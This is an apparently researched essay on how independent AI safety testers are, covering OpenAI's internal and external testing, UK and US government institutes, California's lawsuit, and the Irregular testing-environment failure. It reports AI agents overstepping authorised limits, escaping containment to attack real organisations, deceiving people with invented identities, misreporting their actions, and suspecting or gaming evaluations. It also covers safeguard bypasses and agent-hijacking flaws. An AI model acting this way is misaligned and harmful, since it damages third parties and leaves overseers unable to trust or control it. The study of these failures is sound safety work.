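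These measures were expensive. A company that simply ignored its safety staff would probably not have accepted a fifth more computing on its most important runs. But the attack on Hugging Face had publicly embarrassed OpenAI, and any management might have responded the same way, whoever the testers answered to. When the restrictions began, OpenAI didn't disclose who had decided on them. The testers may have demanded them, or executives may have imposed them after seeing the news coverage.

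The evaluation of Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, and promised to halt development of any model that did until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. By then, Astra might already have reached the Critical level. The testers had warned managers in time to slow the model down, but the managers had to decide how to respond while they were changing the rules for that decision.

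Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that by early September OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra and classed it as Critical. The finding led to stronger controls and delayed some work, but it didn't keep the model from the public for long. That could be the right result if the new safeguards were good enough, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge. OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, had the final say on releasing it.

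### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version gives clearer evidence that a test result can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company said it had shelved the release because the model hadn't met its safety and alignment standards.

Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what its user had authorised, either by using outside tools when that could be unsafe or by continuing without asking permission. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

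Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. That persistence makes an agent useful, but it may also lead the agent to exceed limits set by its user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

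This is the best evidence in favour of Chen's arrangement. The head of safety worked under a research vice president, and when tests found a flaw, the company cancelled a planned product just before an event where it could have shown the product off. Testers in the American weapons programmes often delivered findings that nobody acted on, but this finding had a large and quick effect, although the flaw still had to be repaired.

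It is less clear how much power the testers had. The press accounts quote Jain's reasons but don't report whether her teams proposed the cancellation, whether anybody opposed it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a formal recommendation. Customers would also have noticed this flaw. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report truthfully, so there were both commercial and safety reasons for the cancellation. A harder case would be a model that pleases every customer but could help a few of them do great harm.

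Stopping a release also doesn't protect anyone from damage a model does while it is still inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for giving models to users. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes that attack mainly to a research model meant only for internal use. For such models, testers need the authority to stop an experiment or a training run, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence that they have it.

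### Would separate testers have stopped more?

A single cancelled release is consistent with almost any theory about how reporting lines affect testers. Suppose that testers in a separate department would stop eight of every ten unsafe models, while testers under research would stop four. An unsafe model is twice as likely to be stopped under the first arrangement, but one could easily be stopped under either. To tell the two apart, an outsider would also need to know which unsafe models were released, including any that testers had objected to, and nobody outside OpenAI has that information.

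There is no comparison from the same period either, because after July OpenAI didn't have a second safety department testing the same models and reporting to somebody else. The models had also changed. An agent that works alone for hours can exceed its instructions in ways a chatbot can't, so a team might find more alarming behaviour in September than in June without having become better or more candid.

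Outside pressure increased at the same time. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers about the attack on Hugging Face (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California had opened its own investigation by early September. That month, Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed another incident in which an agent had got around network restrictions during training, and paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models. Three days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although Mint reports that the training incident involved a different model.

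A manager deciding on GPT-6.1 Astra in late September had good reason to expect another accident to be ruinous. In a quieter month, the same test results might have led to a launch with a warning in the system card. A better test of the arrangement would be a safety team objection that would cost the company money to act on, raised when no regulator or reporter was paying attention, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

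### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state claims that OpenAI broke a consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. No court has tested these allegations.

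Much of the complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models. Bonta alleges that the company knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. TheWrap reports a further allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security couldn't reliably contain them. If that is true, staff may have known about the weakness and failed to get it fixed, or the warnings may never have reached anyone who could stop the tests.

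The state also claims that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is worrying as a measure of containment, but OpenAI was finding and recording the failures, and an organisation with weaker monitoring might have recorded fewer.

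In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Leike made a similar accusation in 2024. Bonta's statement doesn't single out the July reorganisation, and some of the events in the complaint came earlier, such as alleged access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that the new reporting line made testing worse. If the allegations are true, they count at least as much against the previous arrangement.

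OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's office complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. OpenAI had not yet responded in court in the first days after the filing.

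California is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant, but another method, such as counting the people misled, could make the sum much larger. The order would matter more to the testers than the money, because it could give them a rule to cite that their managers can't rewrite.

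The lawsuit could also affect what testers are willing to put in writing. The state's lawyers are using OpenAI's own reports of lost control against it, so a cautious manager might ask staff to record less. But ignoring a warning also becomes more dangerous to the company if a court may later read it. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, they might show what the safety teams reported before and after July, and which of their objections the research managers accepted.

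## Government testers: the American and British institutes and ChatGPT Agent

Unlike OpenAI's own safety staff, government testers don't depend on the company for their pay or careers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested OpenAI's products by attacking them, using public money and their own experts. In 2025 they found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf, and OpenAI fixed some of them within a day. But both institutes usually need a developer's consent to test a model before release, and they work for governments that have their own plans for the AI industry.

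### Who pays and directs the institutes

Britain set up its institute in 2023. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the institute's note beside *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so its testers work for a department run by a minister. When the UK government announced the institute's first report on AI trends in December 2025, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This dual role gives the testers quick access to the head of government, but it also means that a senior tester helps shape policies that the test results could discredit.

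CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

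In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

With so little money, the American centre gets some of its tests from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, a private company. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, much as Google DeepMind hides some questions from the people who build its models. The government gets a test it might not have been able to afford alone, but shares control of it with an AI company.

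### What the agreements allow

OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. The British institute has also tested Anthropic's models before release, and it announced partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026, according to AISI. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

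OpenAI kept much of the control over outside testing of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how companies treat outside evaluators. It reported that OpenAI gave some of them a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests, and access with the safety filters switched off. But no evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. A confidentiality agreement covered the pre-release tests, so evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish the results. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system card, though it let evaluators check its summary of their findings for factual errors.

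After release, an evaluator could test the public version and publish without asking OpenAI. That freedom is valuable, but customers are already using the model by then. OpenAI's own staff start even earlier, and they were using GPT-5 widely before the outside tests finished.

The agreements are voluntary, so they don't let either institute order a fix or block a release. The government appoints and pays the testers, but the developer keeps most of the other powers that determine the testers' independence.

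Testers need no invitation to test models with published weights, because anyone with enough computing power can run them. But a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2026 the British institute measured the hacking skills of two models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

### The American approval step

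In June 2026 the US government began to influence releases directly. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, which was reviewing AI products for cybersecurity risks. Hours later, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

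Anthropic had earlier shut off all access to some of its models after the government restricted their use by foreign nationals. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably comply with the restriction, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI's model reached the public on Thursday 9 July, about two weeks after the June announcement, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

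The administration's request had much the same effect as a formal approval step, since customers had to wait. But a bank under the European rules knows in advance what its supervisor will examine and how long each stage may take, while the AI developers had no such guide. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described open questions about the review process, which models it covered, and whether it was really voluntary.

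The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document, the test measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the standard secret may stop developers from preparing for the test, but outsiders also can't check whether the government treats rival companies alike.

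By December the administration was also relying on testers whom the companies would choose. Officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked what role government tests would have if companies set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders (América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a fuller Spanish version of the Associated Press story).

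### ChatGPT Agent, before and after release

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, in July 2025. It can do damage in ways a chatbot can't, because the user may have given it access to email or other accounts. CAISI, the American institute, looked for ways an attacker could take over the agent. The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons.

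| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Early access, to learn how the system worked | Repeated attacks on the safeguards, starting in May 2025 |
| After release | Attacks on the released product | More rounds, continuing through the release of GPT-5 in August |
| Special access | Early version of the product | Unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors |
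| Flaws reported | Two new security vulnerabilities | More than a dozen detailed reports |
| Possible harm | Control of the computers the agent could reach in that session, and impersonation of the user on other websites | Help with biological misuse that the safeguards should have blocked |
| Repair | Within one business day | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to the training of filters, with no times given |

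In certain circumstances, the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found could have let a sophisticated attacker act as the user on any other website where that person was logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester with a shorter deadline might have reported the first conclusion.

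OpenAI described both vulnerabilities as new, and they were in a product that customers were already using, so its own tests had evidently missed them. Drawing on the system card, VentureBeat reports that OpenAI recruited 16 researchers with doctorates and gave them 40 hours to test the agent. OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI credited CAISI's success partly to a team with expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents. The finding may therefore owe as much to the team's mix of skills as to its independence.

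OpenAI's fix took one business day, whereas the American weapon programme had left 19 of 20 known flaws open. OpenAI could make repairs more easily because it ran the service on its own computers and could change it for everyone at once. It also had a strong reason to hurry because the agent was already public. The repair time comes from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

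The British tests included retests from the beginning. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The European bank rules, by contrast, leave the bank to check its own repairs. The British testers met with OpenAI's team about once a week and dealt directly with the engineers. By the end, the testers thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Attacks that worked broadly now required advanced techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them.

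OpenAI disabled account bans during these tests, so the testers could continue after warnings that might have got a real attacker banned. Pentagon programme managers used differences like this between tests and real attacks to dismiss red-team results. OpenAI acknowledged the difference but repaired flaws anyway, arguing that the extra access made the search more efficient. It didn't publish severity ratings for the reports or say how many remained unrepaired.

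### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Even two good teams will miss some flaws, and the overlap between the flaws they find can help estimate how many. Biologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

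For security tests, the first team's finds are the marked fish. If the second team searches independently, the share of its finds that the first team also found should roughly match the share of all flaws that the first team found. This gives the formula:

Total flaws ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ shared finds

Suppose insiders find 24 flaws, outsiders find 15, and 9 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 15 ÷ 9, or 40. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them (24 + 15 − 9), so about 10 remain unseen.

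Now suppose the outsiders start from the insiders' list. They spend part of their time confirming known flaws, so 12 of the 15 flaws they find are ones the insiders also found. In the table, the system has 40 flaws in both cases.

| | Outsiders search independently | Outsiders start from the insiders' list |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' finds | 24 | 24 |
| Outsiders' finds | 15 | 15 |
| Shared finds | 9 | 12 |
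| Different flaws found | 30 | 27 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 30 |
| Estimated unseen flaws | 10 | 3 |
| Flaws actually unseen | 10 | 13 |

In the second case the estimate of unseen flaws falls from 10 to 3, while the true number rises from 10 to 13. A manager who saw only the estimate would think the search was nearly complete, even though the outsiders had found three new flaws instead of six. Under the formula, a large overlap implies that few flaws remain, but here the overlap is large because one team copied the other.

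Even teams that don't share a list may not be independent. If their members went to the same universities and use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate will again be too low. If the teams instead divide the work, and the outsiders avoid everything the insiders examined, the two will have few finds in common. The formula will then give too high a total, though this error at least encourages more testing.

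With such small numbers, luck also affects the estimate. If the independent teams had 8 finds in common instead of 9, the estimate would be 45, and with 10 it would be 36.

The published figures aren't enough to estimate the total number of flaws in ChatGPT Agent with this method. OpenAI hasn't reported how many of the flaws CAISI found were already known to OpenAI's own testers. Counting only the two new flaws would make the overlap zero, and the formula divides by the overlap. The British tests have a further problem because OpenAI was repairing flaws between rounds, which is like removing fish between the biologists' first and second catches.

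A developer could get a usable estimate of how many flaws remain by splitting an outside test into two stages. In the first, outsiders would have technical access to the system but no list of known flaws. After the outsiders and the developer's own team had recorded their results and agreed which flaws both had found, the developer would share its list to help the outsiders find more. But two stages take longer, and few developers give outsiders much time.

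### What Britain published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The British institute, AISI, had tested the model beforehand and published its findings 25 days after the release, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that other people build into their own products, so one successful attack can reach many victims.

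The testers wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the agreed scope of a security exercise, as other models had done in real incidents that summer. They used a second AI system to simulate the whole exercise, so nothing the model did could reach a real computer. They also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

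GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security warnings. After the testers made the limits explicit in the instructions, it still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

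The model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer that counted only requests for permission would have thought the new model was more careful.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the company's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks.

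Both results could be right. Most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while the British testers built their scenarios around an exercise in which an attack might seem useful. A model could improve on ordinary work and get worse in that rare situation. This is the strongest argument in the Astra case for letting outsiders design their own tests, because OpenAI's figures alone would have suggested steady progress. The British institute acknowledged a weakness in its own result, which is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently than it would have with real targets.

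The public record contains no evidence that the British institute's finding led to any of OpenAI's safeguards. At the release, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to every customer's use of Astra with outside tools, but it links its new safeguards to the attack on Hugging Face and to Astra's Critical rating. It doesn't credit the institute with any revision in the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the day the institute published, over a similar tendency to exceed instructions, but attributed that decision to internal tests.

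### A harder test in December

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took just over five hours (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*).

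The institute listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The testers had also set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. Some of these conditions made the break-in easier, so the test doesn't prove that the models could break into any well-protected company. But the institute thought more computing power or human help could improve the models' results.

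OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the results came out. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests.

A result like this gives people other than the developer something to fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used it to tell organisations to reassess their risks and disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. A private tester under contract to OpenAI could hardly have got a government agency to issue that advice within a day. The government's interest is also political, since the institute had shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he spoke about the dangers of AI on 30 November. He may only have needed the facts, but political attention could influence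 which tests the institute chooses and when it publishes.

### Pressure from above in Washington

The American centre has less protection from politics. In 2026 it stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

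Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that a closer connection to the President could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, because an official with the power to strengthen a testing office can also weaken it, as a Secretary of Defense did by cutting the staff of the Pentagon's testing office. An informal reporting line is especially hard for outsiders to judge, because no published rule states which findings go to the White House or whether its staff may change them.

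OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company gains credibility when a respected government body tests its products, so the request doesn't prove that the centre is too friendly to OpenAI. But a tester that needs the companies it tests to lobby for its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The centre does still publish some guidance. In October it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their limits during training or tests. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers and testers to have independent outsiders assess their controls and monitoring. A government can publish such general advice more easily than a report that embarrasses a particular company.

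### The British institute's own failure

Testers can create dangers of their own. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in the British institute's cyber tests took unauthorised action on the live internet. According to the institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, this happened 19 times across 122 runs of two challenges. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

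In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing website GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a public software project as part of a supply-chain attack. The institute couldn't determine to what extent the model understood that it was dealing with a real person.

In April the institute had put an AI agent in a closed test environment, and the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its staff despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, the institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. It therefore knew that models would look for ways around a test, but it still gave some of them a route to the internet.

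The institute disclosed the failure and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It promised to control internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that could stop an agent during a test, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also said containment should no longer depend on whether a model follows its limits. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and, three weeks later, an investigation of the model's behaviour.

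OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own tests that summer, so government ownership evidently didn't make the British test environment safer. The access that makes an outside tester useful also increases the risk, because the institute often works with models whose safeguards are weakened or missing. The British institute would have been an obvious choice to attack that environment before use if a developer had built it. The institute's own environment needs the same test, by a red team that doesn't answer to the institute.

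## Hired outside testers, and researchers without a contract

Developers can also hire outside testers, from individual scientists to security firms. Hired testers often see a model before release, but their contracts may let the developer decide what they publish. In 2026 a fault at one such firm, Irregular, let models from four developers get into the systems of real organisations, and each developer chose when to tell the public. Researchers without a contract choose what to study and can publish without permission. But they usually start testing after release, and the developer can close their accounts.

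### Whom developers hire

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the outsiders a developer might use: individuals who know how to attack systems or have expertise in a relevant subject, academic groups, specialist red-teaming firms, and members of the public competing for prizes. OpenAI chooses testers to suit the model. For GPT-4, it gave priority to expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the danger of a model seeking power, while for DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more.

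OpenAI's staff usually draw up the first list of areas to test, because they have seen the early results. Outside testers can then add to it. This is efficient, but experts are less likely to be looking for a danger that nobody at the company expects.

The company also chooses when testers get access. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, though the findings may be out of date by the release. The finished product is the most realistic target, but by then customers are using it. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. That advantage is also a reason for testers not to annoy the company that grants the access.

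Some findings led to fixes. Outside testers found a kind of request that got past an early DALL-E system's protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before release. When testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a new test. OpenAI chose these examples itself and does not say how many findings it did not act on.

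### Confirming, testing differently, adding expertise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessment into three functions, and testers have a different amount of freedom in each.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion that a model is safe. A reviewer who only reads the test design can't catch mistakes made while running it. OpenAI asked for this kind of review of gpt-oss, its models with published weights, after estimating how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so the reviewers spent several weeks criticising the method instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)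 explains that the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. A similar record for flaws in models would be a step towards the repair plans that European banks must write.

In the second function, which the Forum calls robustness, outsiders bring their own methods or attack the safeguards. The Forum's examples include METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their developers. These testers have the most technical independence. But the Forum suggests giving attackers a list of known weaknesses to save time, which would distort any estimate of undiscovered flaws based on the overlap between different testers' findings. It also allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of this work, so a different method doesn't prove that an outsider was involved.

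The third function of outside testers is to supplement the developer's own assessment with expertise or extra hands. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The specialists rated how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves, and OpenAI used the ratings in its own assessment.

In a system card, "external testing" could mean any of these. Confirming a developer's results might reveal that its test was badly designed, but is less likely to reveal a danger the developer never thought to test for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and the field has no settled way to fund them.

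### What a hired tester signs

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers keep the right to use the work for research and teaching, as long as the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal confidential information without permission. OpenAI must also approve any publication in writing beforehand.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published excerpts of the clause don't limit the grounds on which it may refuse. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after this review, so the clause isn't a general ban on publishing. But the testers don't have editorial control, and readers can't tell what a report contained before the review.

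The broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and whatever the tester discovered by using that model. Since the definition covers individual versions, findings about an early version could stay secret even after a later one is on sale. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, a long wait in this field, except for trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version.

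OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but a testing firm may still hope for repeat business, and that hope encouraged the auditors in Gujarat to be lenient.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published advice for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which asks them to state exactly what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. The playbook cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that relied on unintended shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

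A tester's access can change its conclusions as much as its methods do. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, and a tester who could see only the answers would have reported that reassuring result. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

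The playbook asks evaluators measuring an OpenAI model's capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This makes sense, because a poor setup can make a capable model look harmless. But it also gives OpenAI influence over the test method, when the company already supplies the model and the reasoning records and often pays the evaluators.

### Irregular: one fault, four developers

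Irregular is a security firm in Tel Aviv, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The firm tests whether models can break into computer systems, using invented companies as targets. These exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration connected them to it, according to OpenAI's explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

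The companies' statements and the press accounts give the following picture.

| Developer | Real organisations affected | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | Its own review of test records | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website, in the case it described | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | 4 August |
| Meta | One | From Irregular | 5 August, after a press report that day |
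| Google | Three | From Irregular | 18 September, after a press report |

In its own account, Anthropic calls Irregular its evaluation partner and says it discovered the three incidents in a review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says it stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began, had identified the incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems, all in Irregular's environment.

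Six in 141,006 records is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six. An automatic alarm on the network connection would have been a much better safeguard than spot checks. Experts quoted by Globes thought monitoring could have caught the connection in time to stop the tests.

Neither the tester nor its clients seem to have noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic's earliest dates from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Google's three date from May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that it told Irregular, but Anthropic probably alerted Irregular, which then warned the others. Irregular credited Anthropic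 with finding the fault first, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian account of CNBC's reporting.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack, probably by mistake. Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, reports that Irregular said a customer first made its fault public on 30 July. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier.

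### Who took the blame

Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News. Mann had reported the breach earlier the same day in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing a source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own arrangements, including how it detects unusual behaviour during a test and who authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

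Constantin reports that OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an explanation that allows for some responsibility on both sides. Anthropic went further in July: "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified the cause as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. The two statements are compatible because a client can accept responsibility for a supplier's mistake, and doing so gives the client a reason to inspect the next test environment before using it.

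Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. It told the Guardian that it hadn't considered disclosure necessary because the model had done no damage. According to Google, Gemini stopped in all three cases when it recognised that the company was real. Google also made sure that the three companies knew about the breaches.

If Google's account is right, its model behaved better than at least one competitor's. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, which didn't stop after realising that it was inside real companies' systems. Researchers would have learned from that comparison in August, when politicians and the press were already discussing the other three developers, but Google's silence delayed it, even though the result favoured Google.

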